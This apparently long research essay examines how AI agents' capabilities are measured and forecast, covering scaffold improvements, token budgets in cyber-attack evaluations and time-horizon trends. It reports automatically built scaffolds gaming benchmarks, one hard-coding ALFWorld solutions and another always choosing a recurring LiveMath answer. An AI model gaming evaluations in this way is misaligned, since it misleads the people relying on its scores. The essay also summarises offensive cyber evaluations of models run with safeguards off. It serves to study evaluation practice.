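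The disagreement is narrower for messy tasks whose results are hard to check. Even the commenter who thought reinforcement learning had already brought out most of what models can do accepted that they might fall short of their ability on such tasks. For example, Anthropic had Claude run a small shop and thought many of its mistakes happened because it lacked better prompts and business tools. Developers have put far more work into coding agents than into shop agents, so a shop agent's score is more likely to be out of date soon.

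The same commenter proposed bounding the hidden ability by assuming that a model could do as well on messy tasks as on equally hard tasks from its training. This is a sensible first estimate, but someone has to decide which training tasks are equally hard. Another participant objected that a rough bound can't assure anyone that a model is safe, because evaluators can't know what they have missed. The rise of reasoning models supports that objection because, as one of the sceptics about scaffolds acknowledged, it showed that better training could still bring out a great deal of ability.

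One commenter suggested directly testing whether the best models of 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's models with the best possible elicitation. The measurements from 2026 don't quite do this, but some show how much a better scaffold can improve the same model's performance.

### Gains measured on fixed models in 2026

The largest gains come from having an AI system write the scaffold. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), stronger models built scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini on four tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. The builders could use 5% of the questions for practice. The best scaffold raised average accuracy from 49% to 91%, and every builder improved the average. The gains came mainly from moving work out of the model into ordinary code, sending each type of question to its own routine, and enforcing the answer format. On one of the tests, the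 builders found rules that reduced the questions to a fixed procedure.

In *Self-Harness* (2026), automatic changes to the scaffold raised three models' scores on three benchmarks while the model, tools and budget stayed fixed. Scores also rose on tasks that had not been used to guide the changes. The largest gain was GLM-5's, from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated everyday apps.

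Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, asked what such gains consist of. Let s(e₀) be a model's score in the original scaffold and s(e₁) its score in the improved one. They add two more conditions: e₀⁺, the original scaffold with as much compute per task as the new one, and e₁⁻, the new scaffold with any detected shortcuts switched off. The total gain then splits exactly into three parts:

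s(e₁) − s(e₀) = [s(e₁) − s(e₁⁻)] + [s(e₀⁺) − s(e₀)] + [s(e₁⁻) − s(e₀⁺)]

The brackets measure, in order, how much of the gain came from fitting to the benchmark, from extra compute, and from everything else. In the 21 cases with a significant gain, fitting to the benchmark accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra compute for 14%. The remaining third or so is an upper limit on general improvement, because the researchers may have missed some shortcuts.

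The most extreme case used a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Its scaffold grew from 66 lines of code to 503 and solved every task without calling the model, because Claude Opus 4.8 had written the rules into the code. On LiveMath, a multiple-choice mathematics test, all three automatic methods found that one recurring answer option was always correct when it appeared. Testing on held-out questions did not expose this shortcut, because the same option appeared in them too. The small model's new scaffold answered all 53 questions with that option correctly, but only 22 of the other 71.

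The LiveMath result is a reason for caution about *Self-Harness*, since its unused tasks came from the same benchmarks as the others. Automatic scaffold improvement also shows no clear advantage in comparisons at equal cost. Ding and colleagues cite *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) for the finding that it does not reliably beat making several attempts in parallel or revising one attempt. In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026), an improved scaffold succeeded on 65.7% of ALFWorld tasks and the original on 64.2%, a difference that could easily be chance.

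On SWE-bench, more of the gain looked real. Two of the small Qwen models gained 27 and 33 points on the tasks used to improve the scaffold, and shortcuts and compute explained at most half of each gain. Two others gained 8 and 12 points, none of it explained by shortcuts or compute, but then did worse than before on new tasks. Opus 4.8, by far the strongest model in the study, gained nothing on SWE-bench.

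Training the model as well as changing its scaffold can improve it further. *HarnessForge* (2026) improved the scaffold and trained the model to work in it over several rounds, and the score rose from 69.3% to 77.2%. The trained models did much better in the scaffolds they had trained with than in others. This training requires access to the model's weights or to a developer's fine-tuning service, so forecasts need to allow for more improvement after release when a model's weights are public.

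These measurements support the sceptics' view for strong models on the coding tasks that developers train for most, as did the earlier test of Claude Code and Codex. They give more support to the essay's view for weaker models and unusual tasks, where a good scaffold can add tens of points.

Fitting a scaffold to one benchmark is a flaw if the score is meant to measure general ability, but the narrow fit may not reassure a safety evaluator, because someone who wants to do one harmful thing needs only a scaffold that works for that task. In the ALFWorld case, though, the knowledge in the scaffold came from Opus 4.8. A stronger model that is able and willing to write the scaffold could perhaps have done the task itself, so an estimate of how far a weak model can be improved must state who or what improves it.

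## Choosing how much compute the agent may spend

The simplest way to get more out of a released model is to let it work for longer. Users can do this without writing a scaffold or training anything, but an evaluator has to stop each run somewhere, usually with a token budget. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes testing hacking skills in May 2026 with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. Six of the tasks would take a human expert an estimated eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt but was less reliable on the sixth. When AISI removed the budget, the model solved the sixth every time too.

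### Why a capped failure is a missing observation

When a scaffold stops a run at 2.5 million tokens, the evaluator learns only that the agent had not succeeded by then. The agent might have succeeded at 3 million tokens or at 300 million, or it might never have succeeded. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Medical trials produce censored observations when they end while some patients are still alive, because the researchers know only that those patients survived at least that long. An evaluator who counts the stopped run as proof of inability is assuming that the agent would never have succeeded, however many tokens it was allowed.

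Many failures are not censored by the token budget, because the agent stopped making progress before using it up. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, recorded why each run ended. When agents could resubmit and were told whether each answer was right, 39% of the unsuccessful runs on Terminal-Bench hit the token budget, compared with about 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. The other unsuccessful runs ended because the model kept submitting much the same answer, so extra tokens alone would probably not have helped.

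A curve of success against tokens keeps the information that a single score throws away. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at one task with a budget of 80 million tokens. One attempt succeeds after 4 million tokens, four after 15 million and one after 60 million, and four fail. The success rate is then 10% at 5 million tokens, 50% at 20 million and 60% at 80 million. In general, if κᵢ is the number of tokens at which run *i* first succeeds, the curve over *N* runs is

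S(t) = (number of runs with κᵢ ≤ t) / N

One set of long runs therefore also gives a score for every smaller budget, but the scores for small budgets can be too low because the agent was planning for a larger one. As METR (2026) points out in a review of capability metrics, someone who expects to work for a week chooses a different strategy from someone who expects to work for a day. Similarly, an agent that knows it has 80 million tokens may spend the first 5 million exploring.

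A cap also distorts comparisons between short and long tasks. Longer tasks usually take more turns, and each turn re-sends the transcript, so a budget that doesn't affect ten-minute tasks can stop most runs on day-long ones. The agent then appears worse at long tasks partly because it ran out of budget.

### Scores at larger budgets

AISI's 2026 study *More compute, more capability* measured how much agents' scores rise with their token budget. About 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks, which are self-contained hacking exercises, took agents at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million. The latest models did even better with more than 100 million. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier post by AISI and the security firm Irregular, reports that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points. On simulated company networks, AISI found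 gains of up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no plateau.

Increasing the token budget from 1 million to 10 million raised performance by about 25% on the software benchmarks Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro. The gain on mathematics and academic questions was about 22%, with budgets of up to 5 million tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The importance of these gains depends on the budgets evaluators already use. McFadyen and colleagues, whose paper gives the technical details, ran six models from Claude Opus 4 to GPT-5.4 in one ReAct scaffold and measured the gain beyond the usual published budget. Where published budgets vary, the table uses the top of the range. The last column divides the gain by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in tokens.

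| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain between them | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 1 point |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 12 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 6 points |
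| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

The 1.3-point gain on Terminal-Bench is small, but it is fairly steep given that the largest budget was only 37% above the usual one. All six models were still improving on it at 10 million tokens. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro were close to flat, much as METR found when it gave Claude Code 32 million tokens.

On HealthBench, which grades replies to medical conversations against doctors' criteria, every model's score levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit, and the models had no tools on HealthBench. McFadyen and colleagues add that the scaffold or the AI grader could also have caused the plateau.

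AISI also recalculated its cyber time horizons, defined as the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. At the frontier, the horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, which would shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half months.

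The direction of these results is more trustworthy than the exact numbers. In May, the longest task in the suite took 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon appears to be longer than any task AISI had. AISI also said then that success rates without the 2.5-million cap were too high to calculate a horizon. The later study used a penalised fit, which pulls extreme estimates back, so the 14-hour figure may depend heavily on the penalty.

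Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a similar effect. It normally allowed 2 million tokens per task, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that when the firm reran GPT-5.3 Codex's failures with 10 million tokens, the model's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Some of that rise would have happened without the extra tokens, because the model got a second attempt at each task it had failed.

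AISI concludes that newer models gain more from extra compute, which would make a fixed budget more misleading with each release. In McFadyen and colleagues' data, this holds clearly for cyber tasks, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench. On the other three benchmarks, the gain from extra tokens had little relation to a model's release date. The newer models' advantage came mostly from solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently, and less from using fewer tokens. They also did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found a plateau at some number of tokens in every release period it covered, so increasing the budget eventually stops helping.

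### How many tokens a long task takes

To see what budget a task needs, AISI took the cheapest successful run by any agent on each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks. It then compared the tokens used, *T*, with the time a skilled human would take, *h*. The two follow a power law,

T = a × hᵇ

where *a* is a constant and AISI puts the exponent *b* at roughly 0.7 to 1.0. At 1.0, a task that takes a person twice as long costs an agent twice as many tokens. At 0.7, it costs 62% more.

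AISI's simulated network attack "The Last Ones" would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. If the power law holds, a similar attack that takes a person 40 hours would need between 30 × 2⁰·⁷ ≈ 49 million and 60 million tokens. A capable model could therefore fail a test with a budget of 50 million. Evaluators should allow well over 60 million, because these figures estimate the fewest tokens a successful run would need.

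The published exponent is uncertain because AISI's examples imply a different one. AISI says that a one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. Between a minute and an hour, time grows 60-fold and tokens grow about 1,000-fold, which implies an exponent of about 1.7. The examples may be imprecise, or the published exponent may describe time as a function of tokens. In the second case, *b* would be between 1.0 and 1.4, and the 40-hour attack could need 80 million tokens.

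Individual tasks can also fall far from the line. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six long cyber tasks within 2.5 million tokens. The human times are uncertain too, since an earlier estimate for The Last Ones was 14 hours. The data exclude tasks that no agent solved and successes that earlier budget limits prevented. Most of those missing runs would have been on long tasks and used many tokens, so the true exponent may be higher.

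The formula can't be run backwards to convert a time horizon from one budget to another. Suppose the budget rises 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. With *b* between 0.7 and 1.0, the longest task that the most efficient successful run could finish within the budget would become 20 to 72 times as long, but AISI's estimated horizon grew only sevenfold. The power law describes the most efficient run by any agent on a task that somebody has already solved, whereas the horizon measures how reliably one model succeeds. The horizon therefore also counts the model's inefficient runs and the tasks it can't do with any budget, and a larger budget removes only the failures caused by running out of tokens.

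*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found the same separation on a set of mathematical programming puzzles. The tokens spent per correct answer grew more slowly than human solving time, but the chance of success fell exponentially as that time increased, so reliability limited the models more than the number of tokens needed for a correct answer.

### One long attempt or many short ones

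An agent with a budget of 50 million tokens can make one run of 50 million or ten runs of 5 million. If success occurred at random, at a constant rate of λ per million tokens, both options would have the same chance of failing. The chance that all ten short runs fail would be (e^(−5λ))¹⁰ = e^(−50λ), the same as for the long run.

Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, the second of AISI's technical papers, that successful runs on the same task tend to need similar numbers of tokens. If nearly all successes on a task take between 15 million and 25 million tokens, ten attempts capped at 5 million each will almost certainly all fail, and so will any more the evaluator adds.

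McFadyen and colleagues compared one run at the largest budget with ten runs at a tenth of that budget each, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget raised the score from 41.7% to 60.6%. On HealthBench, the share of tasks with an answer scoring above a set threshold rose from 50.1% to 78.4%, so the plateau there applies to single long runs. The two software benchmarks and FrontierMath gained only 3 to 6 points, and only near the largest budgets. Newer models generally gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, three of them did better with one long run, though that comparison used only 12 problems.

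Ten attempts are useful only if somebody can tell which one succeeded. A hacker can see whether an exploit worked, but a patient can't easily pick the best of ten pieces of medical advice. Feedback also matters when an agent submits repeatedly within a run. McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit up to 999 answers, and on Humanity's Last Exam resubmitting added 25 points when the agent learned whether each answer was correct and 9 points when it did not. Evaluators should choose a submission rule that fits the conclusion they want to draw, because a score that counts the best of many answers is a poor measure of the first answer a user would get.

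### Running a budget sweep

An evaluator can measure the curve in six steps:

1. Set the largest budget from the longest task, treating the power law's estimate as a minimum.
2. Turn on compaction, and remove limits on turns and time that could stop a run before the token budget does.
3. Run every task several times. Record the tokens at each first success and the reason each failed run ended.
4. Plot success against tokens on a logarithmic scale, with the longest tasks on a separate curve.
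5. Test whether the curve has flattened. If it is still rising, increase the budget or report the last score as a lower bound.
6. Repeat a sample of tasks at smaller budgets that the agent knows about, to check the early part of the curve.

For the flattening test, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the largest budget *B* with the score at half of it:

g = (S(B) − S(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2

They call the remaining growth weak if *g* is below 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, the last doubling must have added less than 0.3 points. In an evaluation with 500 runs, one late success adds 0.2 points and two add 0.4, so a single run can change the verdict. Even with no late successes, the 95% upper limit on the gain is about 3/500, or 0.6 points, which is 2 points per tenfold increase. This limit assumes independent runs, but repeated runs of the same task are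 correlated, so the real uncertainty is larger. Evaluators should report the number of late successes next to the verdict.

A curve can also be flat because the budget is too small for any attempt to succeed. Counting only full completions of The Last Ones would have given a flat line at zero from a few thousand tokens up to 30 million. AISI avoids this by counting how many of the attack's 32 steps an agent completes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low count and Mythos Preview at a high one, and only Mythos Preview's plateau suggests that the test had little left to measure.

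The report should include the curve, the share of failed runs that hit the budget, the number of attempts and submissions, and any feedback the agent received. But when McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that publish scores on these benchmarks, 42 gave no token budget.

AISI kept the small 2.5-million cap to compare models over time and to keep strong models from solving everything. Those are good reasons to report a score at that budget alongside the full curve, but such a score can't support a claim that a model is unable to do something.

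### What long runs cost

In March 2026, AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, an evaluation of the size Jorgensen and colleagues describe, with five runs on each of 107 tasks, would cost about $5,350 per model. *SecProbe* (2026) estimates a cost of $5,000 for running 353 security tasks once with each of nine models in two scaffolds, or 6,354 attempts in total. An evaluator with about $5,000 can therefore test many models briefly or one model thoroughly.

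The discount on re-sent input keeps the cost of long runs down. *SecProbe* lists GPT-5.6-Luna's prices as 20 cents per million input tokens, 2 cents per million if the provider has recently processed them, and $1.20 per million output tokens. If 95% of a 50-million-token run is recently processed input, 4% is new input and 1% is output, the run costs about $2, compared with about $10.50 without the discount.

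Irregular suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In the earlier example of ten attempts, at a flat 20 cents per million tokens, each success costs about $10 with a budget of 5 million tokens, $6.60 with 20 million and $15 with 80 million. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for a company that wants the job done cheaply. A safety evaluator should use a larger one, because the sixth success appears only at 60 million tokens and someone with a strong motive might be willing to pay $15 per success.

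Falling prices let a user buy more compute even if the model never changes. If tokens become four times cheaper over a model's period of use, a user who spends $50 per attempt can eventually buy what $200 buys on release day, so the evaluator should test at $200 per attempt on release day. METR's review cites research showing that a fixed level of capability gets much cheaper over time, while reaching the frontier still requires higher spending.

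On some tasks, more tokens don't make up for a weaker model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards off, broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of compute, and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

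### Predicting expensive runs from cheap ones

Jorgensen and colleagues suggest why scores rise so steadily with the logarithm of the budget. On a single task, the chance of success climbs steeply once the budget reaches the amount that the task typically needs. If the amounts needed for a benchmark's tasks vary widely and are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in the budget lets the agent solve about the same number of additional tasks, so the steep curves for individual tasks add up to a nearly straight line. Scores stop rising when the agent has no more solvable tasks left, and the straight line can't be used to predict when that will happen.

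The researchers found that 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. Those runs use at most 20 million tokens in total, while the full evaluation, with 535 runs of up to 50 million each, could use nearly 27 billion. But new models also solved tasks that earlier ones had not, and the researchers found it hard to predict which ones. When a run stops at 1 million tokens without success, it is hard to tell whether the model needed 20 million tokens or could not solve the task at all.

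Runs with small token budgets are a reasonable way to rank models or to notice that a new one deserves closer study. To claim that a model cannot do a long and dangerous task, an evaluator still needs long runs on tasks of that length. AISI is working on better forecasts of high-budget performance. Anyone who has a set of long runs can test a forecasting method now by fitting it to the first few million tokens of each run and checking its predictions against the rest.

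## Extrapolating agent scores to models not yet built

An evaluator can rerun an existing model to see how it would do with more tokens or a better scaffold. But for a model that nobody has built yet, the only option is to extend the trend in earlier models' scores. Researchers have mostly used such trends to predict either a future model's score on a particular benchmark or the length of the tasks it will be able to complete. We can now check past forecasts of both kinds.

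### From a release date to a benchmark score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, make their prediction in two steps. The first fits a straight line that gives the capability rating *z* of the best model released by date *x*:

z = cx + d

The second converts the rating into *y*, the share of a benchmark's tasks that the model completes:

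y = σ(ez + f)

Here *c*, *d*, *e* and *f* are numbers fitted to past models, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The curve keeps forecasts below 100%, and near the top the same improvement in rating adds fewer points. If *ez* + *f* rises by 1, a score of 50% becomes 73%, but a score of 88% becomes only 95%.

The straight line uses only frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had outscored. The S-curve uses every model with a score, because Pimpale and colleagues expect rating to relate to score in the same way for weak and strong models.

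Substituting the first equation into the second gives y = σ(ecx + ed + f), an S-curve in the release date, so a forecaster could fit that curve directly to dates and scores. But going through a rating lets the forecaster use more data. A new agent benchmark may have scores for only a few frontier models, while ratings cover many models, and the weaker ones help to fit the second step.

Pimpale and colleagues tried two ratings. One is the Elo score from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. By the usual Elo formula, a model with a 400-point lead wins about ten comparisons in eleven. The other, PC-1, is a weighted sum of a model's benchmark scores, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. Statisticians call this the first principal component.

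PC-1 comes from earlier work by Ruan and colleagues on "observational scaling laws". A developer can learn how capability grows with compute by training a series of models of increasing size, but few others can afford to. Ruan and colleagues instead used the published scores of existing models, and found that a single component explained around 80% of the variation in benchmark scores. Their method can predict the performance of a new model family only after someone has tested some of its models on several benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues wanted forecasts for models that nobody had tested, so they needed an input available in advance.

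They considered two inputs, the release date and the logarithm of the training compute. They predicted the score from each input in three ways (directly, through Elo and through PC-1), which makes six variants. To compare the variants, they took 38 models with scores on six benchmarks and divided them into four groups in order of release date. They fitted each variant to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the root-mean-square error for frontier models, √(average of (predicted − actual)²). An error of 0.08 is about 8 percentage points.

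| Route to the score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The date did better than compute in both two-step routes. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that this is because it reflects both growing compute and better algorithms. For their agent forecasts, they used the variant that combines the date with Elo, which was second-best, because most developers no longer publish training compute and many frontier models lacked the benchmark scores that PC-1 requires.

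The backtest is weak evidence that agent scores can be forecast a year ahead. Some of its test windows covered only two months, and each contained few frontier models. The six benchmarks test skills such as general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, and none is an agent benchmark, so the backtest could not show what happens when scaffolds improve.

### The forecasts for January 2026

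Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified in a simple scaffold with a shell, a Python tool and a file editor. Each run was limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in this scaffold, while the same model scored 62.2% in the best public scaffold. They therefore made two forecasts for January 2026. The low-elicitation forecast, which used only their own runs, was 54%. The high-elicitation forecast, which added the best scores from public leaderboards, was 87%.

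By that date, mini-SWE-agent, the scaffold that offers only a shell, had scored over 74%. Anthropic had reported the best score, about 81%, for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost the same in early February. The low forecast was about 20 points too low, roughly twice the typical error in the backtest, and the high forecast was about 6 points too high.

The predicted gap between the two scaffolds was off by more than either forecast alone. We can measure the gap in log-odds, ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)), which equals *ez* + *f* and corrects for the curve flattening near 100%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the simple and the best scaffold were 1.2 units apart. The forecasts implied that the gap would widen to 1.7 units by January 2026, but it shrank to about 0.4.

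The most likely reason is that developers had by then trained their models to use tools. The low-elicitation curve was fitted mostly to models that had learned little about working in a shell, so it underestimated models with that training. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models, then new, might make their forecasts too low. The comparison isn't exact, because mini-SWE-agent has no file editor and its runs may have gone past 50 messages. Still, a forecaster who fits one curve to simple scaffolds and another to the best scaffolds is implicitly forecasting the elicitation gap too.

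The high-elicitation forecast did better on dates. It predicted a score of 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April. With a simple scaffold, the forecast for reaching 90% was January 2028. The high-elicitation forecast was close partly by luck, because its curve did not match how progress happened. The best score barely moved between November and February, then rose 13 points in about two months.

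The high forecast also assumes that a perfect agent would score 100%. If 5% of the tasks were faulty and no agent could pass them, the formula would be y = 0.95σ(ez + f). A score of 93.9% would then correspond to log-odds of 4.4 instead of 2.7. Near the top of a benchmark, a small error in the assumed maximum score causes a large error in the model's underlying rating, and in any predictions for other benchmarks that use that rating.

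The paper also forecasts scores of 55% and 66% for January 2026 on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. The two forecasts are close probably because few people had worked on scaffolds for Cybench, not because better scaffolds couldn't help. On RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, the median date for matching human experts is December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. That interval of nearly eight years fairly reflects how few models the team had, but it is too wide to help anyone decide when to repeat a test.

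### From a release date to a length of task

Forecasts of benchmark scores stop being useful once models approach the maximum score. METR's time horizon avoids this by measuring difficulty in human working time, which has no upper limit, although any particular suite only contains tasks up to a certain length. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For the remaining tasks, it uses estimates or times from quality checks.

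METR then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. The curve gives the probability of success on a task that takes a human a time *h*, and we can write it as

p(h) = σ(β(log₂ H₅₀ − log₂ h))

where *H*₅₀ is the 50% time horizon and β describes how quickly success falls each time the task doubles in length. Solving for the task length at which the agent succeeds with probability *p* gives the horizon at any other success rate:

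Hₚ = H₅₀ × 2^(−ln(p/(1 − p))/β)

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These values imply that β is about 0.57. The curve predicts that GPT-5 would succeed on 66% of one-hour tasks and have a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring one would take many very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could completely change the result.

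An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time on average, but its success rate can vary widely between tasks of that length. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon alone is therefore little help in predicting whether it can do a particular two-hour job.

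The final step is to plot the horizons of successive frontier models against their release dates. If the horizon was *H*₀ at date *t*₀ and doubles every *D* months, then at date *t* it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^((t − t₀)/D)

METR also tried a straight line and a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date, but the exponential fitted the data through March 2025 much better. METR rejects a logistic trend, which would eventually level off, because growth has not yet slowed. Without a slowdown in the data, tiny changes in the measurements can greatly change the estimated plateau.

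### Three doubling times and one projection

In March 2025, METR estimated that the time horizon of AI agents was doubling about every 7 months. The estimated doubling time fell to 4.3 months in January 2026 and to 3.6 months in November 2026, as Faisal (2026) reports for the latter in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. At these rates, the horizon would grow by a factor of 3.3, 6.9 or 10 in a year.

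The fall in doubling time from 7 months to 4.3 exaggerates how much progress sped up in 2025, because the 7-month figure came from models going back to 2019 and the 4.3-month figure came from recent models only. The long-run doubling time in METR's January 2026 update was still 196 days, or 6.4 months. Progress did speed up, though. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

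Choosing between the long-run and the recent rate can matter more than anything else in the forecast. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. The end of 2026 was 13 months later, so the two rates give

- 5 × 2^(13/7) ≈ 18 hours with a doubling time of 7 months
- 5 × 2^(13/4.3) ≈ 41 hours with a doubling time of 4.3 months.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, had to decide how much weight to give a recent speed-up in the growth of time horizons. According to her post *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the speed-up was real, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Seven weeks later, METR estimated the horizon of the new Claude Opus 4.6 at around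 12 hours, and Cotra wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

She also cautioned against taking the 12-hour figure literally, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or almost 16 months of progress at 4.3 months per doubling, so one new model's horizon is weak evidence about which trend is right.

### The harder tasks of November 2026

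METR's older tasks had become too easy to measure the strongest models reliably, so *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports results on a new suite, TH2, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Faisal, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and the exponential trend has continued.

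If "a work week" means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, this year's result is close to the projection with a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a month to spare. It is also at Cotra's 80th percentile, so she gave a result at least this high about a one in five chance. But her forecast was for the older suite, and most of the human times in the new one are estimates, so the close match doesn't justify much confidence in either number.

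Projecting the new figure forward a year gives about 280 hours if the doubling time is 4.3 months, and 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work, if it is 3.6 months. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from after the January update, had predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending and could no longer expand so quickly. The November figures show no slowdown yet, but the argument still applies to 2027.

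Models did much worse on the new tasks that require judgment. In one, they had to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, rated "borderline above the bar", while every model from a year earlier was "clearly below the bar". The models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. METR had already used a task of this kind in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5, using a dataset of conceptual arguments with human ratings.

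Faisal notes that there are too few judgment tasks to fit a trend. The move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year may be fast progress, but nobody can convert it into a doubling time. A forecaster who applies the 3.6-month figure to research planning therefore assumes that judgment improves as fast as coding, which the evidence so far doesn't support. Judgment could well improve more slowly, because reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer.

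Companies' own records show a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its models do worse on the tasks its employees give them than on the checkable tasks in METR's original suite. Faisal also describes an analysis by the investor Ramez Naam of internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Naam estimated the 80% horizon on real work at about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave about 5 and 11 hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

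Those ratios are probably too rough to use as correction factors. Employees choose which tasks to delegate and define success themselves, and their tasks often depend on company knowledge that METR's self-contained tasks don't require. But the direction is believable, because METR itself found that scores dropped substantially when people judged all of an agent's work instead of relying on automatic tests.

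Forecasts that rely on a general rating have the same problem. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two with the highest ratings on the group's capability index, which combines many benchmarks much as PC-1 does. A rating can rank models correctly and still be a poor guide to when they will be good enough for a job, because that depends on the second equation, which nobody has fitted for most kinds of work.

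### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2025, some forecasts were too high and others too low. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* found that four 2025 models, from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, were one to three months ahead of METR's 7-month trend, which puts their horizons only about 10% to 35% above the trend line.

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, also predicted faster progress than occurred over the same period. It projected a score of 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August, but the best score that month was about 75%, as a reader pointed out under tdo's post. Another reader took GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against the scenario's faster-than-exponential trend, which projected a horizon of 4 hours by the end of the year.

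The simple 7-month trend would have badly underestimated 2026, even though the 2025 results made it look like the safe choice. The record is too short to show that any one method is best, and most of these forecasts concern the same few models, so their errors are not independent. Forecasters should probably give a range that includes both the long-run rate and the recent one, without treating either as the default.

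### Trends that mix models, tools and budgets

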